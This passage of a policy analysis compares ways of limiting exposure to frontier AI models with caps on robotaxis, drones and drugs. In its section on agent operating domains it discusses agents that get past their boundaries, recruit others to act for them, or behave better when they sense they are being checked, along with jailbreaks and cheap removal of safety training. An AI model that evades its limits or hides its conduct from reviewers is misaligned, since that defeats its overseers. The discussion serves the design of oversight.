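Officials defend these measures on grounds of security and speed. They wanted to be sure that developers had adequate safeguards before millions of people got models that can find and exploit software flaws. Commerce kept its controls on Anthropic for 18 days and OpenAI's restricted preview lasted 13, while NHTSA took eleven months to decide on Zoox's exemption. A formal procedure that slow would be a serious weakness if a dangerous jailbreak were spreading.

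Critics from across the political spectrum describe the result as licensing without rules. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), from the left-leaning think tank Center for American Progress, argues that the framework is voluntary only in name. Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute told Semafor that it was a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime". Semafor also reported concern in the industry that companies left out of the briefings might not volunteer for a review they know little about.

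Keeping the benchmark secret is easier to defend than keeping the review procedure secret. A developer that knew the exact tests could train a model to score just below the threshold, but it would gain no such advantage from knowing who reviews a model, how long the review takes and how to contest the result.

The legal basis for the export controls is also in dispute. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (Mayer Brown, 2026) sets out the problems. Commerce relied on a law about emerging technologies and a rule about foreign military intelligence. It treated use of a model over the internet as an export, although it had concluded in three published opinions, from 2009 to 2014, that remote use of cloud software is not an export. Congress is considering a bill to give Commerce power over remote access, which suggests that the department may not have had that power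 in June.

Mayer Brown accepts that public evidence supports the concern about foreign military intelligence, but doubts whether that concern can justify a rule against every foreigner in the world. A customer of Anthropic with employees in Canada has sued to overturn the order. If a court ruled that Commerce exceeded its powers, companies would have less reason to join the voluntary framework, because the government could not restrict those that stayed out.

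Anthropic complied with the order but argued that withdrawing widely used models over one narrow jailbreak would, as a general standard, essentially halt new releases across the industry. It still wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases through a statutory process that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts. In its announcement, OpenAI asked for a "repeatable process" but did not call for a statute. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, points out that the order rules out licensing but creates the benchmark that a mandatory system would need.

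### Bills in Congress

Three proposals in Congress would put release limits into law. None had passed as of 4 December, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). All three would let the government block dangerous models and would create a regulator within the Commerce Department, which imposed the controls in June.

- **The MONITOR Act**, from Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model.
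- **The FRONTIER Act**, from Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, would create the power to block models but set no binding federal safety standards.
- **The SAFE AI Act**, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would also let the government require limits on how fast models' capabilities grow. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

The MONITOR Act would be the strictest limit on release, because no model could be released until the regulator decided. A slow regulator could then keep a good model off the market without refusing it, as happened with GM's Origin robotaxi. If the regulator instead had a power to block releases, it would have to spot a dangerous model in time to act. Without binding standards, developers might also find it hard to predict what would lead to a block.

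### The European power to restrict a model

Under Article 93 of the EU's AI Act, the European Commission may ask the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it, where this is "necessary and appropriate". The Commission may also require a provider to comply with its duties under the Act, or to reduce risks after an evaluation raises serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk, such as a large-scale threat to public safety. Before it acts, the Commission may hold a formal dialogue with the provider and make any commitments the provider offers legally binding. These powers have applied since 2 August 2026. Providers do not need approval before release. If a provider ignores a request to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

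## Which of these limits carry over to AI

The older limits apply to cars, drones and pills, which are easier to count than uses of an AI model. Each limit still has a rough counterpart in AI, and developers already use parts of all of them.

| Limit | What is counted | Control point | Evidence returned | Exit condition | Nearest AI equivalent | Does it exist today? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
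| Vehicle cap | Vehicles built in 12 months | Factory | Crash and monthly reports | Expiry after two years, or new standards | Cap on users, requests or running copies | Partly. Some tiers cap users, and most other caps save computing power |
| Robotaxi area limit | Roads, speeds and hours, not cars | The car's software | Crashes, miles, stranded cars | State approval of each wider area | Limits on an agent's tools, networks and settings | Partly. Users and developers set them, and no regulator approves them |
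| Drone limits | Weight, force of impact, drones in use | Pilot or operator | Accidents, and flight hours under the proposed rules | Waiver or certificate | Limits on the harm one request or agent can do | Partly, as filters on security and biology requests |
| REMS | Enrolled patients and authorizations | Pharmacy | Harms, authorizations, delays | None stated in advance | Verified access | Yes, but apparently with no duty on users to report harm |

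### Caps on users, requests and copies

A volume cap suits AI when each harm is small and happens often enough to count. Suppose a new model gives dangerously wrong medical advice in one conversation out of 100,000. If the developer caps the first week at a million medical conversations, about ten people get such advice, and the developer can learn from those cases and repair the model before lifting the cap. At a hundred million conversations, about 1,000 people would get it in the same week.

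The developer still has to find those ten cases, though. A car crash usually leaves a police report, but someone who took the wrong dose may never connect it with a chatbot. The developer sees only the conversations, and it would have to check a sample of about 300,000 to have a 95% chance of including even one case. Doctors can't read that many in a week, so another AI model would do most of the checking, and it would make mistakes of its own.

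The unit a cap counts matters as much for AI as it did for cars. A cap on users limits how many people can get bad advice. A cap on requests slows anyone who needs answers in bulk. A cap on running copies matters most for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks over many steps, such as running programs or sending messages, with little or no help from a person. The caps of 75 and 25 in Anthropic's higher security tiers count people, including every administrator. Subject to ordinary usage limits, each of those people could run many agents at once, so the number of people is as poor a measure of exposure as the number of cars is of miles driven.

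Volume caps fail where one user can cause very large harm. Suppose one user in 100,000 would successfully use a model to build a weapon. If 1,000 randomly chosen people have access, the chance that at least one of them is such a person is about 1%. With 100,000 people the chance is 63%, and with a million it is close to certain. The developer would have to keep the cap near 1,000, and with so few users it would do better to select them individually than to rely on a cap.

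The FAA's limits on how hard a drone may hit someone are a better model for such cases. AI developers can similarly restrict what a single request or agent can achieve, for example with a classifier that blocks help with viruses or a cap on an agent's spending. Anthropic used this reasoning when it released Fable 5 to everyone with safeguards. But a jailbreak can get around a model's safeguards through wording alone, and a pilot has no comparable way to make a half-pound drone heavier.

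### An operational design domain for an AI agent

A geofence for an AI agent would limit the tools, networks and settings in which it may act. It would need more entries than a car's operational design domain (ODD), because an agent has no single location. Here is what one might look like for an agent that repairs the software of an online shop:

| What the ODD sets | Example | What can enforce it |
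|---|---|---|
| Networks | The shop's code store and one test server | A firewall outside the agent |
| Tools | Read and edit code and run tests, but not publish | The software that runs the agent |
| Credentials | One key that expires every day | The system that issues keys |
| Amount | 20 copies, four hours each, $200 of computing | Billing and scheduling software |
| Supervision | A person approves each change before customers get it | The publishing system, if it refuses unapproved changes |
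| Subject matter | No work on payment data | Partly the agent, which has to recognise such data |
| Safe stop | Undo half-finished changes, give up the key, alert a person | The agent, with a forced shutdown as a backup |

Ordinary software can check the entries near the top without understanding what the agent is doing, just as it can check whether a car is inside a map boundary. The ban on payment data depends on the agent recognising that data, as a ban on driving in fog depends on the car recognising fog. The last entry corresponds to a car's stable stop and is just as easy to get wrong, because an agent that halts halfway through reorganising a customer database could do more damage than one that finishes.

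The largest difference between a robotaxi and an AI agent is that an agent pursuing a goal may find a way past its boundary, while a robotaxi doesn't look for one. In July 2026, supposedly isolated AI agents reached outside systems. The enforcement mechanism therefore has to be somewhere the agent can't change it. An agent can also cross the boundary using permitted tools. If it is allowed to send email, it can ask a person or another agent to do what it is not allowed to do, so the ODD has to cover what the agent can get others to do.

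The limits also have to match how independently the agent acts. Toh and Jain (2026) propose a scale of independence from 0 to 4 in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*. At 0 the system only answers prompts, and at 1 it uses tools within a single exchange while a person confirms. At 2 it carries out longer plans with human checkpoints, like the agent in the table. At 3 it works for long periods with authority over outside actions. At 4 it can acquire resources, start other agents or change how it is deployed. An ODD for an agent at 4 would be of little use unless someone else controlled every mechanism that enforced it.

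Supervision can produce better evidence for widening an AI agent's limits than driving in good weather does for a self-driving car's. When a person reviews each change before it takes effect, the record shows what the agent would have done without the reviewer. If reviewers find no serious errors in 3,000 changes, the 95% upper bound on the serious error rate is about one in 1,000. Twenty copies each proposing five changes a day would reach 3,000 in a month. The bound is too low if reviewers miss errors or if the agent behaves better when it can tell it is being checked.

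Parts of such an ODD exist. Besides requiring network controls in its higher tiers, Anthropic sorts security products by how far customers can steer the model. With Anthropic's approval, a firm may give customers finished reports from its staff or a defensive tool that hides the model's raw output. Anthropic does not yet accept applications for products that let customers prompt the model directly. OpenAI confines Daybreak to internal work and to systems that the user owns or has permission to test. But these limits come from contracts and the organisation's own statements. No agency approves an agent's ODD as the California DMV approves a robotaxi's.

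### What verified access lacks

Verified access broadly resembles the REMS for lenalidomide. In both, users have to qualify, a central system checks them, and the supplier can cut them off. They differ in who vouches for the user, what the system checks, and who has to report.

A doctor who prescribes lenalidomide is licensed by the state, not by the drug's maker, and prescribes for a patient. In the AI programmes the applicant fills both roles, because a security firm describes its own work and requests access for its own staff. Anthropic gets some independence by accepting outside credentials, such as testers' professional certificates or a firm's membership of an international forum of incident response teams. This is a sensible start, but these credentials are not licences to practise, and the worst penalty a developer can impose is withdrawing access to its own model.

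Anthropic also requires in-house attack teams to confirm that somebody with authority over each system approves every test in advance. This is the closest equivalent to a prescription, but the team confirms it only once, in its application, whereas a lenalidomide patient needs a new authorization for each supply of at most 28 days.

The AI programmes can monitor use more closely than a pharmacist can, because a classifier can check every request, whereas a pharmacist never sees what a patient does at home. But a pharmacist must see a negative pregnancy test before dispensing to a woman who could become pregnant, and the AI programmes require no comparable evidence about the system under attack. A developer could require the system's owner to place a code on it, as website owners already do to prove ownership to search engines. The model's tools would then block attacks on any address without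 the code. This would work for live websites but less well for software that a tester examines on a laptop.

Reporting is the weakest part. Pharmacists and manufacturers have to report pregnancies on lenalidomide, but AI developers rely mostly on their own records. Anthropic requires participants, except some organisations, to let it keep their data so that it can look for misuse. Those records contain what a user asked, but not, for example, how a later attack affected a hospital. Neither company's rules appear to oblige users to report harm or near misses. In Project Glasswing, Anthropic expected partners to share information with one another as far as they could, and promised a public report within 90 days. It published a progress report after 45 days, but chose the contents itself.

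The approvals also seem to have no end date. Anthropic let Glasswing members keep their access to current models without a new review. OpenAI has something like an expiry date, but only as a side effect of retiring old models, so it doesn't depend on how anyone used them. OpenAI will remove GPT-5.5-Cyber from its developer platform on 1 February 2027, and users who want GPT-6 Cyber instead need a separate approval.

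### Four assumptions that AI breaks

Inferring a low failure rate from a record without failures assumes independent uses, an unchanged product, early users who resemble later ones, and limited harm per use. AI strains all four assumptions. Independence fails differently than it does for cars, which meet rare conditions by chance, because some users of a model search for its weaknesses on purpose. A million ordinary requests without a failure are therefore little evidence about what somebody could find in a week of trying. Once one person publishes a jailbreak, the failure rate can jump from almost zero to a high level on every copy in the same afternoon. Hours of skilled attack are a better denominator for the failure rate than requests. Because the copies share the weakness, a developer can also repair every hosted copy at once.

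AI models are also updated more often than most products. Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 each had at most about three months of public use before a successor arrived. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024), which examines whether drug-style approval would suit the strongest models, adds that other companies also change them by retraining them or building tools around them. These changes make it hard to say when a new product begins or which incident reports belong together, whereas the records of thousands of patients on one drug all concern the same molecule.

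The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023), based partly on interviews with 20 experts, describes how the FDA lets a maker of medical software agree in advance on a list of changes that need no new approval. A new use always needs approval. An AI developer could similarly publish which changes require new evidence, such as new weights, new tools or looser safeguards. According to the same report, the FDA clears some devices because they resemble earlier ones, so after several generations a device can differ greatly from the one the agency first examined. Successive AI models could drift in the same way.

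Vetted users differ from the public, so early access reveals accidents, needless refusals and lost credentials but almost nothing about strangers with bad intentions. Developers could learn more about ordinary users by choosing the next group at random. If 200 organisations qualify, for example, a developer could let 100 start three months early and compare the two groups.

The most serious problem is with the fourth assumption, that harm per use is limited. Suppose the chance that an incident harms more than x people is 1/x. The worst of 100 incidents would then typically harm about 100 people, and the worst of 10,000 about 10,000. A regulator who lifted a cap after 100 incidents would probably have seen nothing close to the worst harm that followed. Treating the worst event on record as the worst possible one is a mistake that Carpenter and Ezell, following Nassim Taleb, call the "Lucretius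 problem". Deliberate testing doesn't fully avoid it, because testers try only what they can imagine. Stress tests of the mortgage market before 2008, for example, did not include a severe enough fall in house prices.

### Published weights and rival models

A cap on Zoox's vehicles works because only Zoox supplies them. An AI developer's limits last only while it is the only source of what it limits.

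Removing the safeguards from a published model is cheap. Toh and Jain cite a study in which researchers removed the safety training from the 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2 for under $200 of computing. Tests of the published model are therefore a poor guide to the altered versions people run. Toh and Jain would keep the weights of the strongest models private but encourage open weights for weaker ones meant for learning. That seems right, since limiting a model that can do little harm burdens its users without preventing much harm.

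Weights can also be stolen. Carpenter and Ezell point out that few people would want to seize a drug that failed its trials, whereas somebody may well want to steal an unreleased model. Capping users at zero doesn't reduce this risk, so the limit's effectiveness depends on how secure the servers are.

Rival models are an even harder problem. The FDA can require generic manufacturers to run an equally safe programme, but nobody can make a foreign AI company adopt Anthropic's access tiers. Developers could at least notice when a rival catches up by regularly running the tests they use on their own models on the strongest downloadable model. Rivals may catch up in some abilities before others, so a limit on one ability could become pointless while a limit on another still works.

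### The argument over an "FDA for AI"

Most of the published debate is about whether a government should approve AI models before release, as the FDA approves drugs. Several objections to approval also apply to limits on exposure, and others are arguments for such limits.

One dispute is over what to regulate. According to Carpenter and Ezell, approval works for drugs because the regulator can identify the product and the firm, see that trials are taking place, and measure known harms such as liver damage. They find that AI mostly lacks these conditions, though they think these could develop with experience. The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) concludes that the FDA's methods suit particular applications best. Because nobody can list all the harms of a general-purpose model in advance, it suggests borrowing from financial regulation for such models. The Ada Lovelace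 Institute, by contrast, wants approval gates both for the model itself, because risks spread from there, and for high-risk uses.

Who should limit exposure to an AI model depends on the kind of harm. Only the company running the model can see a stranger's requests for help with an attack, so that company should set the limits on misuse. A hospital that uses a model to advise patients can confine it to one ward and compare its results with another ward's, which the model's developer could not do.

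A second objection is that nobody understands the risks well enough to certify anything. Lyons (2026), in *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy*, written for the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, argues that a drug's properties are fixed and its risks measurable, while a language model's behaviour is open-ended. Lyons reasons that if developers can't eliminate their own models' false statements, a government certificate would give a false sense of security. This is a good argument against certificates, but a limit on exposure doesn't certify anything. According to the Ada Lovelace Institute, the FDA allows only small, narrow experiments with gene editing while the risks are unclear. Lyons's objection does apply to exposure limits in the case of catastrophic misuse, because small exposure can still lead to great harm and a year without incidents is weak evidence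 of safety.

Lyons would rely on companies' self-restraint, reinforced by lawsuits, and cites Project Glasswing as proof that no mandate was needed. The government probably would not have discovered the danger before Anthropic did. But Anthropic also decided alone, a month after Lyons wrote, that it could release a model of that strength to the public. DJI's no-fly zones likewise lasted only until the company decided to remove them. Lawsuits can discipline a developer whose model gives bad advice, but no company could pay the damages from a catastrophe.

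The AI Now Institute's most useful finding for designing limits is that the FDA's power is greatest just before a drug reaches the market and drops afterwards. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study that supports this. Five years after a group of drugs was approved in 2008, companies had completed 26 of the 85 follow-up studies they had promised. Carpenter and Ezell argue that before approval, companies behave well because their newest products earn the most and each one needs the regulator's agreement. A regulator can keep some of that power by making permission expire or widen in stages, so that the company has to come back. AI developers would come back often because they replace their models quickly.

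The AI Now Institute notes that drug regulation has a second safeguard, because doctors can refuse to prescribe a drug and insurers can refuse to pay for it. AI has few equivalents. Cyber insurers might become one if they refused claims from customers who ran agents outside an agreed operational design domain.

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, dislikes FDA-style approval but argues that the informal American system is in some ways worse. The FDA follows an established process on technical grounds, and a system set up by Congress would provide public reasons and chances to appeal. Cato objects that nobody outside knew what had made Fable 5 too dangerous or what would make it safe enough. A formal process can also act quickly, as when California banned Waymo from its freeways within six days under published rules.

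Compliance costs are a fair concern with any of these systems, and Lyons warns that established companies can absorb them far more easily than start-ups. The Ada Lovelace Institute suggests lighter requirements for small companies with fewer users. This is another form of volume cap, with the same strengths and flaw. It makes sense for a chatbot that sometimes gives bad advice, but a start-up with 500 customers and a model that can design a virus should face the full requirements.

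Toh and Jain's proposal comes closest to a system of exposure limits. It has three tiers. Anyone may use the models for learning, identified users get stronger models for research and development, and vetted organisations get the strongest ones under recorded access. A model's tier T is the highest that any of four ratings gives it:

T = max{T_C, T_A, T_D, T_S}

The ratings cover capability (C), autonomy (A), the consequences of failure in the model's field (D), and its declared use and demonstrated safety (S). As in the European drone assessment, reducing a smaller risk doesn't help until the largest one comes down. A model can be placed one tier higher until its developer shows that it is safe, which is a simple exit condition. Independent bodies would set the tiers.

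Toh and Jain accept that this would concentrate capability in fewer hands and that some weights would leak anyway. A larger gap is the lack of detail about their scale. They define the breadth of access as a number from 0 to 1 that must fall as capability rises, but they don't say how many users 0.3 would be or how much evidence would move a model from 0.3 to 0.5. The older systems can help fill in these details.

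### A worked example

Suppose a developer releases a model that can find and exploit software flaws, with standard safeguards for the public and fewer for approved security teams. The numbers below are illustrative, but each rule adapts a feature of an older system or fixes one of its failures.

| Term | Rule for the tier | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Amount | 100 organisations, 20 people in each, 10 running agents per person | Zoox's first stage of 50 cars |
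| Setting | Agents may attack only systems that carry the owner's code | Robotaxi operating areas |
| Repeated check | New proof of the owner's permission every 28 days | Lenalidomide prescriptions |
| Users' reports | Lost credentials, harm, or an agent outside its limits, within 24 hours | Pharmacists' reports of pregnancies |
| Developer's reports | Agent hours, blocked requests, suspensions and delays, every quarter | Lenalidomide reports and the proposed drone rules |
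| Review date | Access expires after six months | Part 555 exemptions |
| Expiry or breakdown | Users return to the standard safeguards | The failed clozapine database |
| Suspension | Immediate, with a hearing within 21 days | California's rules for robotaxis |

The tier could have at most 2,000 people and 20,000 running agents. The developer could calculate a rate of harm from agent hours, but not from a count of approved users. Six months is shorter than a car exemption, but the developer will probably have replaced the model at least once by then. NHTSA's rule that an old exemption continues while the agency considers a renewal should not carry over to AI.

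A firm expiry date is tolerable if users return to the standard safeguards when their approval ends. In June, Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) described frustration among cybersecurity and technology customers when Fable 5 and Mythos 5 went offline together. Under these rules, a security team that lost its approval could still check its own code the next day.

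The developer could expand the tier to 300 organisations once it met three conditions. The first is that outside testers have tried 60 times to join with false credentials or use a borrowed account, and failed every time. By the rule of three, the chance of such an attempt succeeding is then below about 5%. The testers shouldn't repeat the exercise until all 60 attempts fail, because controls that let in one attempt in 20 would pass about one batch in 20 by luck.

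Users must also be reporting what goes wrong. A lack of reports could mean that nothing happened or that nobody reports, so the reviewers would stage a few near misses, telling only one person at each organisation, and count the reports that arrive. Finally, software makers should have repaired at least half of the serious flaws that the tier's users reported more than 90 days earlier. If they can't keep up with the flaws that 100 organisations find, adding 200 more organisations would mostly add to the backlog of repairs.

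The developer would suspend an organisation after one confirmed attack from its approved account. If the same jailbreak appeared at several organisations, the developer would suspend the whole tier until it had a fix, because every copy of the model shares the weakness. The tier would end for any ability that a downloadable model could match on the same tests, unless the reviewers found that the checks still slowed attackers down. It would also end if the public safeguards became precise enough that security teams no longer needed an exception.

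Somebody other than the developer should judge these conditions. The makers of fast-acting fentanyl removed no doctor for improper prescribing in five years, and an AI company has a similar financial reason to keep its customers. The independent body Anthropic suggested for large security projects could do this if it also surveyed teams the developer refused and teams that never applied.

Teams may hide mistakes for which they could lose access, which weakens the reporting duty. The rules could protect anyone who reports an honest error within 24 hours. The owner's code would hinder some legitimate research, and small teams would find the paperwork harder than banks would.

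This design fits cybersecurity because defenders can repair a flaw and most attacks do limited damage. It would fit poorly where a model could help with biological weapons, since no number of months without an incident could justify expanding that tier to thousands of strangers. There the developer should restrict what the model does for almost everyone and individually approve the few laboratories that need more access.

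A developer could adopt all of these terms without a new law, and could drop them just as easily. Congress could make them harder to drop, without having to approve models, by requiring developers to publish the terms of their restricted tiers, follow them, and give 60 days' notice before loosening them.
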